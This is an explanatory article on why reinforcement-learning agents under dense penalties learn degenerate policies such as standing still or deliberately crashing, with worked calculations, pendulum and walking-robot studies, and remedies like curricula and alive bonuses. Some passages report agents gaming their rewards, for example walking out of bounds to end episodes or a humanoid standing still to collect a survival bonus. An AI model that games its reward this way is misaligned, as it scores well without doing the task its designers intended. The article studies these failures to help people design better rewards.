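# Degenerate policies under dense penalties in reinforcement learning: standing still, deliberate collision and other ways of avoiding penalties

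## How avoiding penalties can pay better than doing the task

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a simulated street, a video game or a conversation. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more frequent. Engineers have used the method to produce game players, walking robots and current language models. Negative rewards are usually called penalties, and an agent may incur one for a collision, a fall, wasted energy or a wrong answer.

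An agent that is bad at its task, as nearly every agent is at first, collects many penalties when it tries. It may collect fewer by doing nothing, or by taking one large penalty that ends the attempt. Simulated walking robots have learned to stand still, and the wolf in a small hunting game learned to run into an obstacle, which ended the game. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a degenerate policy scores well by avoiding penalties without attempting the task. Two forms recur: holding in place (standing still, staying parked or declining to answer) and deliberate collision (accepting a penalty that ends the episode).

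### Policies, returns and episodes

At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, the policy selects an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning changes the network's internal numbers. The sum of the rewards over one attempt is called the return, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course for newcomers, gives maximising it as the agent's goal. Because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, defines the aim as a policy with the highest expected, or average, sum of rewards. The task affects this aim only through the rewards, so if standing still has the highest expected sum, it is the best policy by this definition.

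An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal, crashes, falls or runs out of time. The agent receives no rewards or penalties after that, so an agent on course to lose another 50 points does better by ending the episode early, while one on course to earn 10 does better by continuing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) repeats a colleague's story, which he warns is second-hand, about an agent learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, and the agent learned to walk out.

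The return often also discounts later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Gao (2021) explains in the university lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that a factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance, at every step, that the next step never comes. Discounting matters here because the reward for completing a task tends to come at the end, while the penalties come along the way. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 points thirty steps away counts for about 7.4, while a penalty on the next step counts almost in full. Postponing a penalty also makes it count for less, and the legged robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) learned to wait and then run at the last moment.

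*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes many learning algorithms as repeating two steps, first estimating from experience how well the current policy scores and then using that estimate to choose a new policy. The new policy is generally similar to the old one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, enforces this similarity, as OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of the same online course, explains. Once an update has shifted the probability of an action by a set fraction, usually between 10% and 30%, shifting it further in the same direction brings no additional gain. This keeps training stable, but it also means that the learner moves toward a very different policy with a much higher return only if a chain of small improvements leads there.

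### A route with hazards

A small example shows how these pieces produce a degenerate policy. An agent has to walk a 30-step route to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10. A collision gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode, and every episode ends after at most 100 steps. The route has n equally spaced hazards, the last of them at the goal, and the agent gets past each one with probability q, which is 0.9 for a novice and 0.99 for an expert. There is no discounting.

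The agent reaches the goal only if it passes every hazard, which happens with probability qⁿ. Otherwise it crashes. The expected return of an attempt is therefore

10qⁿ − 10(1 − qⁿ) = 20qⁿ − 10.

A novice that gets past any single hazard nine times in ten has only a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122 chance of getting past 20, so the attempt is worth −7.6. Holding in place meets no hazards and earns 0, so the novice does better by staying where it is. With only three hazards, the same novice succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the attempt is worth +4.6. The expert, which gets past each hazard with probability 0.99, succeeds against all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, and its attempt is worth +6.4.

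It helps to have a name for what varied. Penalty density, a working term and not an established one, is the penalty per step that an agent of a given skill can expect while attempting the task in a given environment. To calculate it for the route, we need the expected length of an attempt. The hazards divide the route into n stretches of 30/n steps, and the agent walks a stretch only if it has passed all the hazards before it, so the expected number of steps is

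(30/n)(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = (30/n)(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q).

Dividing the expected collision penalty, 10(1 − qⁿ), by this length gives a penalty density of n(1 − q)/3. The density depends on both the number of hazards in the environment, n, and the agent's failure rate, 1 − q, so calling an environment densely penalised makes little sense without specifying the agent. On a route with 20 hazards, the novice loses 0.67 points per step and the expert loses 0.07, which is less than the 0.10 that the novice loses with 3 hazards.

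Without a step cost, attempting beats holding when qⁿ exceeds one half. Attempting is therefore better for the novice with up to 6 hazards and for the expert with up to 68. Both limits correspond to a penalty density a little above 0.2 points per step, so on this route density alone nearly determines whether attempting is better. A different prize or a longer route would change that.

### What a step cost changes

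Designers who see an agent standing still often add a step cost, a small fixed penalty at every time step. This is a reasonable but incomplete fix. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) describes a self-steering vessel that would have earned zero reward by stopping at a safe spot, so the designers imposed a constant "living penalty".

Suppose every time step carries a penalty of 0.5. An agent that stays in place until the time limit now loses 100 × 0.5 = 50 points. If it can find something to hit on its first step, it loses 10 for the collision and 0.5 for the step, 10.5 in all, and the episode ends. The novice attempting the route among 20 hazards lasts 13.2 steps on average, so the step penalty lowers the expected value of its attempt from −7.6 to −7.6 − 6.6 = −14.2.

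| | Novice, 20 hazards | Novice, 3 hazards | Expert, 20 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the goal | 0.122 | 0.729 | 0.818 |
| Expected steps in an attempt | 13.2 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| Collision penalty per step | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| **No step cost:** attempt | −7.6 | +4.6 | +6.4 |
| Hold in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash on the first step | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Step cost 0.5:** attempt | −14.2 | −9.0 | −7.3 |
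| Hold in place | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Crash on the first step | −10.5 | −10.5 | −10.5 |

In the first column, a degenerate policy earns the highest return under both rewards: holding without the step cost, and deliberate collision with it. In the other two columns, attempting the route earns the highest return under either reward. Density and skill determine whether attempting the route is best, and the step cost mostly determines which degenerate policy is best when it isn't.

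For the novice among 20 hazards, attempting the route has the highest return only when the step penalty is between about 0.09 and 0.20. Holding still is best below that range, and crashing is best above it. A designer might find this range by luck or by tuning, but the agent would still crash in 88% of its attempts, and the range shifts as the agent's skill changes during training. With only 3 hazards, attempting the route is the novice's best option at any step penalty up to about 0.56.

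The vessel's designers calculated their penalty so that a vessel following a clear path at a tenth of its top speed would receive a net reward of zero. A vessel that sails well therefore earns a positive reward at each step and has nothing to gain from ending early. By contrast, on the route with a step penalty of 0.5, even a flawless walker loses 15 points in penalties to gain a prize of 10.

### True optimum or trap

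An agent may stand still for either of two quite different reasons, which are hard to tell apart by watching it. The fixes that can help depend on which reason applies.

It may be that the reward really does rank the degenerate policy first. As Knox and colleagues put it, a performance measure creates a ranking over policies, and a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. Gao's notes contain a textbook illustration in which nobody has to worry about flawed learning, because the best policy comes from exact calculation. A robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns. One exit pays +1, another costs 1, and each move goes astray to one side or the other with a total probability of 20%. Everything then depends on the reward for an ordinary step:

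- Below −1.6284, the robot generally heads for the nearest exit, which from the starting corner is the one that costs 1.
- Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest way to the good exit and accepts some risk of falling into the bad one.
- Between −0.0221 and 0, it takes no risk at all, and at one square it will bump into a wall again and again until chance carries it sideways.
- Above 0, it avoids both exits for ever.

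Deliberate collision and a behavior similar to holding in place are at the two ends of this list, and both are optimal. Similarly, on the hazard route, if the step cost is above about 0.69, a walker who never fails does better to crash on the first step than to walk 30 steps to the prize. A larger collision penalty can make holding in place the better choice. If the collision penalty on the route were 100 instead of 10, with no step cost, the expert's attempt to pass 20 hazards would be worth −10, and an agent would need to pass each hazard with a probability above 0.995 to do better by trying than by holding in place.

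In the other case, the reward is sound, but the learner has settled on a degenerate policy that is a local optimum. Any small change makes it worse, although a quite different policy would score higher. Policies are often pictured as points on a landscape whose height is the return. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, sort such landscapes into four classes by difficulty. The hardest class has several optima, so a search that only follows the local slope may end at a poor one. The novice among 20 hazards, with no step cost, is at such an optimum. Holding earns it 0, and trying a little more often lowers the return. An expert earns 6.4 by walking the route under the same reward, so the reward ranks the policies correctly.

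That last step assumes that an agent can reach expert skill. If the hazards are partly unpredictable, and no agent can pass one with a probability above 0.95, the best possible attempt is worth −2.8 and holding in place is optimal. The reward is unchanged, but limits on what the agent can see and do restrict the return it can achieve. A designer who examines only the reward will miss this.

The practical test is to score a competent policy, hand-written if necessary, under the same reward. If it scores below the degenerate policy, longer training and better exploration won't help, and a stronger optimiser will only find the degenerate policy more reliably. If it scores higher, the reward can stay as it is and the training needs work, though changing the reward may still be easier. When trained policies show a pattern of bad behaviour, Knox and colleagues similarly recommend checking whether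 the reward explicitly encourages it.

In 2018, Irpan judged that poor local optima are more common than rewards with an unintended best solution, based on considerable experience but not a count of cases. Many reports of degenerate behaviour do not give enough information to tell which of the two occurred. In preliminary trials with a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle, *OptLayer* (2017) found that with a collision penalty of 20 the robot never learned avoidance, while a penalty of 1,000 reduced collisions but discouraged exploration. The second result looks like a poor local optimum, but confirming this would require a competent policy's score under the larger penalty.

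### Why the learner stays there

Agents tend to stay in a local optimum because they learn from their own behaviour. As Irpan writes, "Your data comes from your current policy", so an agent that stands still collects data about standing still.

If the agent attempts the hazard route in a fraction p of its episodes and holds in place in the rest, with no step cost, its expected return is p(20qⁿ − 10). Training can raise this return by improving the skill q or by changing p. For a novice that always tries, improving q from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.6 points. Cutting attempts to nine in ten episodes adds 0.76 and is surely easier to learn, since it requires no skill. Skill affects the return only in episodes where the agent tries, so improving it adds less as p falls. At one attempt in a hundred, the same improvement in q adds 0.006 points, and the agent has a hundredth of the practice from which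 to learn it. At p = 0 it adds nothing. Trying gives a higher expected return than holding in place only when q exceeds about 0.966, and an agent that has stopped trying can't reach that level because it gets no practice.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derive a similar factor in a simpler setting. Their learner must match an action to a context and receives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If it currently succeeds with probability u, the strength of its learning signal is proportional to u(1 − u). A supervised learner, which receives the right answer whatever it does, has a signal proportional to 1 − u. At a success rate of 1%, the supervised signal is a hundred times stronger. The extra u arises entirely because the reinforcement learner generates its own data. In their problem failure carries no penalty, so learning becomes very slow on long plateaus but still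 moves toward the task. Penalties are worse because they push learning away from the task.

Such a learner can stay wrong for ever, as Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond variance reduction* using a very simple problem. An agent chooses repeatedly between an option that always gives a reward of 1 and an option that always gives 0. The algorithm, a variety of policy gradient, subtracts a fixed baseline from each reward and makes the chosen action more likely if the result is positive. With a baseline of −1, even the option that gives 0 comes out at +1. Each time the agent chooses that option, it becomes more likely to choose it again, and there is a positive probability that it never chooses the other option again. The paper calls this a vicious cycle, in which a bad update produces a worse policy and the worse policy produces worse updates. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each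 of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the worse option, with the share rising as the step size increased.

The result depends on the algorithm, and the problem disappears with a baseline between 0 and 1 or with a plainer form of policy gradient. In practice the baseline is usually a running estimate of the policy's own average return. With that baseline, every plotted run in the three-option experiment reached the best option, though sometimes slowly. Even so, a heavily penalised novice is in a situation similar to the one with the low baseline. Its average return among 20 hazards is −7.6. The first time it happens to stand still for a whole episode, it earns 0, which is 7.6 points better than usual, and the update makes standing still more likely.

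Chung and colleagues also show that an agent converges on the best option if it samples every action with a large enough probability at each step, whatever its policy currently favours. Most algorithms include some randomness for this purpose, but in PPO it typically shrinks as training proceeds, and OpenAI's course warns that the policy may become trapped in a local optimum as a result. Keeping the randomness high does not always prevent this. In *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, Andersson and Doherty (2019) placed a toy robot close to a bad resting place among static obstacles and trained it with PPO, holding the random part of its movements at a large fixed size. The robot still settled in the bad place in four runs out of five. A typical random nudge moved it about ten centimetres, and independent nudges largely cancel out.

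Collapse can also happen without any penalties if the task is much too hard for the agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that almost never produced a correct answer on its task. Nearly every answer scored zero, so the scores didn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Within half an hour, the model went from varied answers to a single kind of short, safe output, while the training job kept running normally.

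On the hazard route, random single steps would do little to help an agent that has learned to stand still. Suppose they move it forward on one time step in twenty. In a full episode it then covers about five steps of the route, enough to meet three of the 20 hazards, with a 27% chance of crashing into one of them. It gets some practice at those three but almost never reaches the goal, so nearly all its experience of walking is of losing points. With only 3 hazards on the whole route, the same novice earns 4.6 points by setting out, which gives it a reason to keep practising.

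## A balancing pendulum whose false optima can be plotted

A neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can plot its return against all of them. Hämäläinen and colleagues therefore also studied a controller that has only one. It balances an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless something holds it upright. Plotting the average cost of an episode against that number shows every optimum. Lower cost is better, so the optima are valleys, and both degenerate policies are among them.

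The controller observes the pendulum's angle α, measured in radians from upright, and applies a torque, or twisting force, of

τ = θα.

Training can change only θ. A negative θ pushes the pendulum back toward upright, a positive θ pushes it further over, and θ = 0 leaves it alone. Each time step costs

α² + wτ²,

so the controller pays for leaning and for effort, and the weight w sets the price of effort. The study averaged the total cost over ten episodes with different starting angles.

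The cost is lowest near θ = −0.1. In this simulation gravity pulls the pendulum over with a torque of 0.098 sin α, which is close to 0.098α near the top, so the best controller applies barely more torque than it needs to cancel gravity. A much stronger push would take more effort and only make the pendulum swing back and forth faster, because the simulation has no friction and the controller doesn't react to speed.

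### Hanging down without effort

The curve has a second valley near θ = 0. The controller there applies almost no torque, so the pendulum falls and stays around the bottom for the rest of the episode, which is a form of holding in place. With a value between the two valleys, such as −0.05, the controller applies some torque but still can't keep the pendulum upright. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare the false optimum near θ = 0 to a simulated humanoid resting on the ground, a behaviour they say is easy to produce by penalizing effort too heavily.

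This is because substituting the torque into the cost gives α²(1 + wθ²) per step. At θ = −0.1, effort adds 1% to the cost of leaning when w = 1 and doubles it when w = 100. At θ = 0, it adds nothing at any w, so raising w increases the cost of balancing but not of hanging.

For moderate values of w, hanging is only a false optimum, because balancing still has a lower penalty. Hanging straight down incurs a penalty of π² ≈ 9.9 per step. If a balancing controller with θ = −0.1 kept the average squared angle at 1, hanging would have the lower penalty for any w above about 890, and better training would not lead to balancing.

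As the valleys get closer in depth, even a method that samples widely is more likely to settle in the wrong one. If a method follows the local slope, the valley it reaches depends on where it starts. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) start their controllers with every weight at zero, which for this pendulum would mean starting in the wrong valley.

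Longer episodes also make the false optimum more pronounced. A pendulum released 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from upright and left alone leans only 5% further after ten steps, and it takes about 140 steps to reach the bottom. If the controller does nothing, a ten-step episode ends before the pendulum can fall far or settle into hanging. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest that this is why training can benefit from starting with a short planning horizon and lengthening it, much as reward curricula start with weak penalties. OpenAI similarly raised the discount factor gradually when training its agents to play the video game Dota 2.

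*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves that when episodes never end, the landscape can be so jagged that it has no slope to follow. This can happen when nearby paths diverge faster than discounting shrinks later penalties. The landscape stays smooth when episodes are finite and the physics is smooth.

### Falling over to end the episode

Simulations often end an episode once the agent has clearly failed, which usually speeds up learning. When the study ended episodes at a lean of more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees), the hanging valley disappeared because the pendulum could no longer reach the bottom. A new valley appeared near θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum in the direction it already leans until it crosses the limit. Every step adds a penalty until the episode ends, so falling quickly keeps the total penalty low, as deliberate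 collision does in other tasks.

A larger θ shortens the fall but makes each step of it more expensive. For a pendulum released at rest, with w = 1 and gravity's pull approximated as 0.098α, the total cost of falling is proportional to

(1 + θ²)/√(θ + 0.098).

The numerator is the penalty per step, and the denominator is the speed of the fall. The ratio is lowest at θ ≈ 0.52, which matches the plotted valley.

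The same equations can show whether falling is a false optimum or the true one. The table illustrates this with approximate calculated scores for a pendulum released at rest 0.5 radians from upright.

| | Balance for 200 steps (θ = −0.11) | Balance for 500 steps (θ = −0.11) | Push over, ending at step 27 (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs only | −20 | −60 | −40 |
| Costs, plus 2 per step survived | +380 | +940 | +12 |
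| Exponentiated rewards | +380 | +940 | +33 |

When the reward consists only of penalties, pushing the pendulum over is a false optimum in a 200-step episode but the better policy in a 500-step one. Balancing keeps accumulating penalties because this controller can't bring the pendulum to rest. A controller that also reacted to speed could do so, and balancing would then be the better policy in the longer episode too.

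The second row adds an alive bonus, a constant reward for each step survived. In the 500-step episode, a bonus of 0.05 per step is enough to rank balancing first, but the valley remains. The fall loses about 1.5 points per step on average, so with such a small bonus a faster fall still scores better than a slower one. A bonus safely above that average also removes the valley. The study likewise found that an alive bonus made the landscape clearly more convex (closer to a single bowl), and it lists a penalty on the terminal step as an alternative.

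Exponentiation turns the costs into positive rewards. The reward for a step becomes

e^(−α²) + w·e^(−τ²).

The exponential reward can never be negative, so ending the episode never increases the return. For small x, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x, so near upright, with w = 1, the reward is about 2 minus the cost. The constant 2 acts as an alive bonus, which is why the last two rows of the table agree so closely for balancing.

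The exponentiated reward flattens out far from upright, so a large error lowers it hardly more than a moderate one. Without early termination, a pendulum hanging straight down with no torque would still collect 1 of the 2 points available at every step. Hämäläinen and colleagues therefore suggest combining exponentiated rewards with early termination by default, so that the designer doesn't have to tune a bonus. In their tests, however, a search for the pendulum's best sequence of torques progressed more slowly with exponentiated rewards than with plain costs.

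*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves theorems about how the sign of the rewards affects the behaviour of an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and values termination at zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action certain to end its existence whenever one is available. If rewards are non-negative, it avoids such actions.

### When survival pays too well

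An alive bonus can also be too large. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker ten times with each of three bonuses, 0, 1 and 5 per step, and tested the trained walkers without the bonus. The walker did best with a bonus of 1. With no bonus it tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced and never took a step.

Mania and colleagues had the second problem with a standard simulated humanoid, which earns 5 points for every step it stays up. Their search method found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps and earned almost 5,000 points. When they removed the bonus during training, they found walking policies that averaged over 11,500 points under the original reward, so standing still was a false optimum.

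The two studies differ on whether a walker can learn without a bonus. They used different learning algorithms and simulators, so the right bonus size probably depends on the algorithm as well as the task. Mania and colleagues suspect that the bonus was meant to help policies with random actions, which keep the body moving anyway.

Lasting longer counts as success in balancing and walking, but in tasks the agent is supposed to finish, positive rewards can give it a reason not to. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents learned from demonstrations and were rewarded for resembling the demonstrator. When that reward was always positive, they failed every task and ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In a task where the episode could also end in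 other ways, always-negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than a neutral reward designed to favour neither survival nor termination.

Robot designers still rely on these remedies. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) includes a survival reward to stop the robot from seeking early termination at the start of training. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant survival reward that also keeps the total reward positive. Other designers clip negative totals to zero.

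*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) goes further and requires every reward term to be non-negative and bounded. Its training method scales a step's reward toward zero when the robot violates a safety limit. This scaling would also shrink penalties, so a severe violation would cancel the penalty for the behaviour that caused it.

*AGILE* (2026) derives the value of a termination from the agent's own learned estimates of future reward, so the size of the penalty doesn't have to be guessed. In five training runs of a humanoid learning to stand up, this led to fewer bad terminations and more consistent results than a hand-tuned penalty.

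### From the pendulum to a humanoid

Hämäläinen and colleagues next trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using PPO and a network with over two million parameters. Episodes lasted up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 seconds, and in some tests they ended early if any body part other than the feet touched the ground. As with the pendulum, early termination removed local optima from the plotted landscape. Unlike with the pendulum, the landscape around the trained policy looked essentially the same with 10-second episodes as with 1-second episodes.

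Episode length mattered much more when the researchers optimised a fixed sequence of movements instead of a policy that reacts to the body's current state. The landscapes for these sequences became noisier as the sequences got longer. With 10-second episodes, training a policy with PPO worked far better than optimising the sequence, even though the sequence had only 5,850 numbers to adjust.

The humanoid tests didn't vary the size of the effort penalty or compare negative with positive rewards. They provide evidence that early termination helps, but the comparison between a hanging pendulum and a humanoid lying on the ground is based on the researchers' experience.

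### What a plot of a large network can show

The humanoid landscapes are also much less complete than the pendulum's curve. Each one shows the return only on a flat slice through the trained policy, spanned by two random directions in the space of the network's parameters. The method comes from *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), which used it on networks outside reinforcement learning.

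A slice with several valleys proves that the full landscape isn't a single smooth bowl, because every slice through such a bowl is also a bowl. It doesn't prove that the landscape has several optima, since a flat cut through one curved valley can show two. A slice that looks simple is much weaker evidence that the full landscape is simple. Hämäläinen and colleagues demonstrate this with a function that has two peaks, of heights 1 and 0.8. In ten dimensions, if the slice passes through the higher peak, the lower one adds less than 0.00001 to the plotted height in about nine slices out of ten. Standing still and walking may be similarly far apart in a network with two million parameters, so a clean plot around a walking policy can't rule out a standing-still optimum elsewhere.

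Random slices also tend to miss the direction of training, because two random directions in n dimensions have an average overlap of roughly √(2/(πn)), or about 0.0006 for two million parameters. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted returns in 27 common test environments and found that they often changed much faster along the learner's own update direction than along random ones. In many environments, the return along the update direction held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply, forming a cliff.

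A trained policy can look like an optimum when it isn't one. At a saddle point, the landscape rises in some directions and falls in others, so the policy can still improve. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) shows that random slices generally misrepresent such points. In an example in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), only about 0.5% of 10,000 random slices revealed the saddle. Both works recommend slicing along the directions of strongest upward and downward curvature, but Hämäläinen and colleagues note that finding these directions takes a lot of computation for large networks.

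Some traps are flat regions with no valley or peak. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained agents to bid in repeated auctions in which a bid below 5 always lost, cost nothing and earned nothing. The most profitable bids were just above 5, so learning moved the agents' bids toward that threshold, and one update too many could push them below it. Every return there is zero, so REINFORCE without a baseline, the simplest algorithm they tested, stops updating and the agent keeps bidding too little to win. Limiting the size of each update kept every REINFORCE run at a high reward, but some runs of a second algorithm, which learns from its own value estimates, still collapsed.

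## Walking robots that learn to stand still

The reward for a walking robot usually has one or two terms for the task, such as moving at a commanded speed, and many penalties for how the robot moves. Designers include the penalties because they want to run the trained policy on a real machine, and a simulated robot with no penalty for effort tends to learn unnatural movements that waste energy and can damage the hardware. But if the penalty for effort is too large, the robot learns to stand still.

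Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, describe both problems. They trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Six penalties applied to the manner of walking, and a robot standing upright and motionless avoids nearly all of them:

| Penalty | What the robot pays for | Cost of standing still |
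|---|---|---|
| Torque | Effort in the 12 joints | Some, because the legs hold up the body |
| Joint speed | Moving the joints quickly | None |
| Foot clearance | Swinging a foot at the wrong height | None |
| Foot slip | Sliding a foot along the ground | None |
| Orientation | Tilting the body | None |
| Smoothness | Changing the torques abruptly | None |

A motionless robot also earns part of the reward for following commands, because that reward peaks when the robot matches the command and fades gradually as the error grows. With the published coefficients, perfect tracking earns 4 points per second, 2.5 for speed and 1.5 for turning. A robot that stands still when commanded to walk at 0.5 metres per second gets about 1.05 of the 2.5 points for speed. Averaged over all training commands, many of which are slow, standing still earns about 2.4 of the 4 points.

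Perfect walking can therefore add at most 1.6 points per second before penalties. The joint-speed penalty alone cancels this gain once the joints move at a typical speed of 2.1 radians (about a third of a turn) per second. A robot early in training that thrashes its legs without getting anywhere incurs the penalties and gains almost nothing.

The network outputs target angles for the joints. Hwangbo and colleagues note that such a policy initially acts as a standing controller, whereas one that outputs torques falls over a lot at first. They consider this an advantage, and it probably is, but it also means that training starts close to the local optimum of standing still.

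### Starting with weak penalties

Hwangbo and colleagues kept the penalties and changed when they applied. They multiplied every cost except the task cost by a curriculum factor, k_c, which started at 0.3 and rose toward 1. After each training iteration they updated it by the rule

k_c ← k_c^0.997.

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger, so the factor rises steadily but never passes 1. It reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. At the starting value, the joint-speed penalty cancels the gain from walking only at about 3.9 radians per second instead of 2.1, so clumsy early walking is more likely to earn more reward than it loses. By the time the penalties approach full strength, the robot can already walk and only needs to learn to do so more efficiently.

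The schedule has two parameters, a starting value and an exponent. The starting value must be low enough to prevent the initial tendency to stand still, and Hwangbo and colleagues say that watching the first hundred iterations is enough to tune it. The exponent must bring the factor to about 0.9 or higher by the end of training, so setting it requires a guess at how long training will take. The researchers suspect that many other rising schedules would work about as well. Designing and tuning the whole cost function for walking took about two days.

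They also had to prevent the opposite failure, in which the robot falls over to end the episode, as the pendulum did. If the penalty for tracking error could grow without limit, an untrained robot would do better by falling, so they used the fading reward, which is bounded. That reward is also why a motionless robot scores so well, so protecting against falling makes standing still more attractive.

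The trained controller worked on the real robot, which ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record. This shows that the training method works as a whole, but not how much the curriculum contributed, because the study's controlled comparisons tested the simulation of the motors. Hwangbo and colleagues call standing still a local minimum of the cost. The robot kept walking as the penalties approached full strength, which is consistent with that description, but it could also have kept walking because walking is itself a local minimum. Scoring a walking and a standing robot under the full penalties would show whether walking has the lower cost.

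Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did test the curriculum. Solo12 is a light, low-cost four-legged robot with an open design, and its reward has the same structure in a simpler form:

r_total = r_vel − k_c r_pen.

Here r_vel rewards the robot for following the commanded velocity, and r_pen is the sum of the penalties. One penalty applies whenever the joints leave their initial pose, so a robot that never moves avoids it completely. Aractingi and colleagues observed that the agent might neglect the velocity reward and stand still, so they started k_c at 0 and raised it linearly to 1.

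They compared four training set-ups, with three runs each. Without the reward curriculum, the robots kept their penalties low but followed the commands poorly, and their results varied more between runs. With no penalties at all, the robots followed the commands as well as the reward could measure, but scored very badly on everything else. Robots trained with the full method followed the commands best and also kept their penalties low.

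In the remaining set-up, the penalties rose gradually but the ground was rough from the start, instead of only near the end of training. These robots also kept their penalties low and tracked poorly. Rough ground increases the penalties a robot incurs when it is first learning to walk, as extra hazards do on the route in the first section, and weakening the early penalties apparently didn't offset this.

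Aractingi and colleagues also began the Solo12 training with slow commands and widened their range over time, but more slowly than they raised the penalties. This second schedule may have worked against the first. Slow commands are easier to follow, but a robot also loses less reward by ignoring them. When the commands cover 30% of their final range, a motionless robot earns about 88% of the maximum tracking reward on average, compared with 32% at the full range. The penalties could therefore be near full strength while walking still earned little more tracking reward than standing still. The robots learned to walk despite this.

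A curriculum changes how the learner reaches the final reward, but the weights in that reward still matter. Aractingi and colleagues varied the weight on power consumption and tested each policy at the highest forward speed, 1.5 metres per second. Raising the weight from 0 to 4 cut power from 17.7 to 10.2 watts and increased the velocity error from 7.9% to 14.5%. At a weight of 20, the robot used 5.5 watts and the error was 27.5%. They recommend 3 or 4 as a compromise and report that training stops producing good policies above 10.

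### Controlled tests on standard tasks

Reward functions for walking robots have so many terms that it is hard to tell which one makes a robot stand still. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, therefore added a single penalty to each of 15 standard simulated control tasks. Each task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step for 1,000 steps. The penalty was the average size of the agent's actions, also between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1.

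In their curriculum, the agent trains first on the task reward alone and then on the full reward. The switch happens automatically once the agent's estimate of its future reward has stayed above a threshold for long enough. Freitag and colleagues combined this curriculum with TD3 and SAC, two common algorithms that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Since each stored step includes both rewards, the agent can reuse its early experience after the switch.

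The table gives average scores under the full penalty for agents that trained with a weight of 1, with four runs per entry.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with curriculum | SAC | SAC with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | −80 | 561 | −118 | 630 |
| Run on two legs | −61 | 202 | −103 | 196 |
| Run as a simulated cheetah | −77 | 92 | 177 | 236 |
| Stand on two legs | 783 | 799 | 787 | 792 |
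| Balance a pole on a cart | 798 | 847 | 911 | 914 |
| Swing a pole up and balance it | 388 | 429 | −76 | −79 |
| Turn an object to a target (easy version) | −732 | −579 | 293 | 11 |

The score of −80 on the finger task is what an agent would get by always choosing to do nothing. TD3 adds random noise to each action so that the agent explores, and with the settings in this study the noise alone has an average size of 0.08, which adds up to a loss of 80 points over 1,000 steps. The four runs differed by only about a point, so all of them had almost certainly stopped moving.

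The same study provides the data for the test from the first section, which scores a competent policy under the same reward. Agents trained on the finger task without the effort penalty averaged 191 when scored with the full penalty, still 271 points more than the motionless agents. The reward therefore ranks the policies correctly, and the motionless agents were stuck with the worse one.

The comparison is less direct for running on two legs. Agents trained without the penalty scored −301 under it, far below the −61 of agents trained with it from the start. A designer who tested only the agents trained without it would wrongly conclude that the reward favours idleness. The curriculum agents scored 202, so a runner that has learned to keep the penalty low does beat idleness. This test therefore needs a policy that is competent at the whole reward, including the penalties.

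The curriculum made little difference on tasks where good performance already keeps the penalty low. A nearly balanced pole needs only small pushes, and standing takes little movement. The curriculum also couldn't help agents that failed to learn the task in the first stage. On some tasks the average fell, as with SAC on the easy turning task, but the four runs there varied so widely that the drop may be due to chance. Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that succeeds in the first stage sometimes deteriorates in the second, and that the result depends heavily on the threshold for switching between stages.

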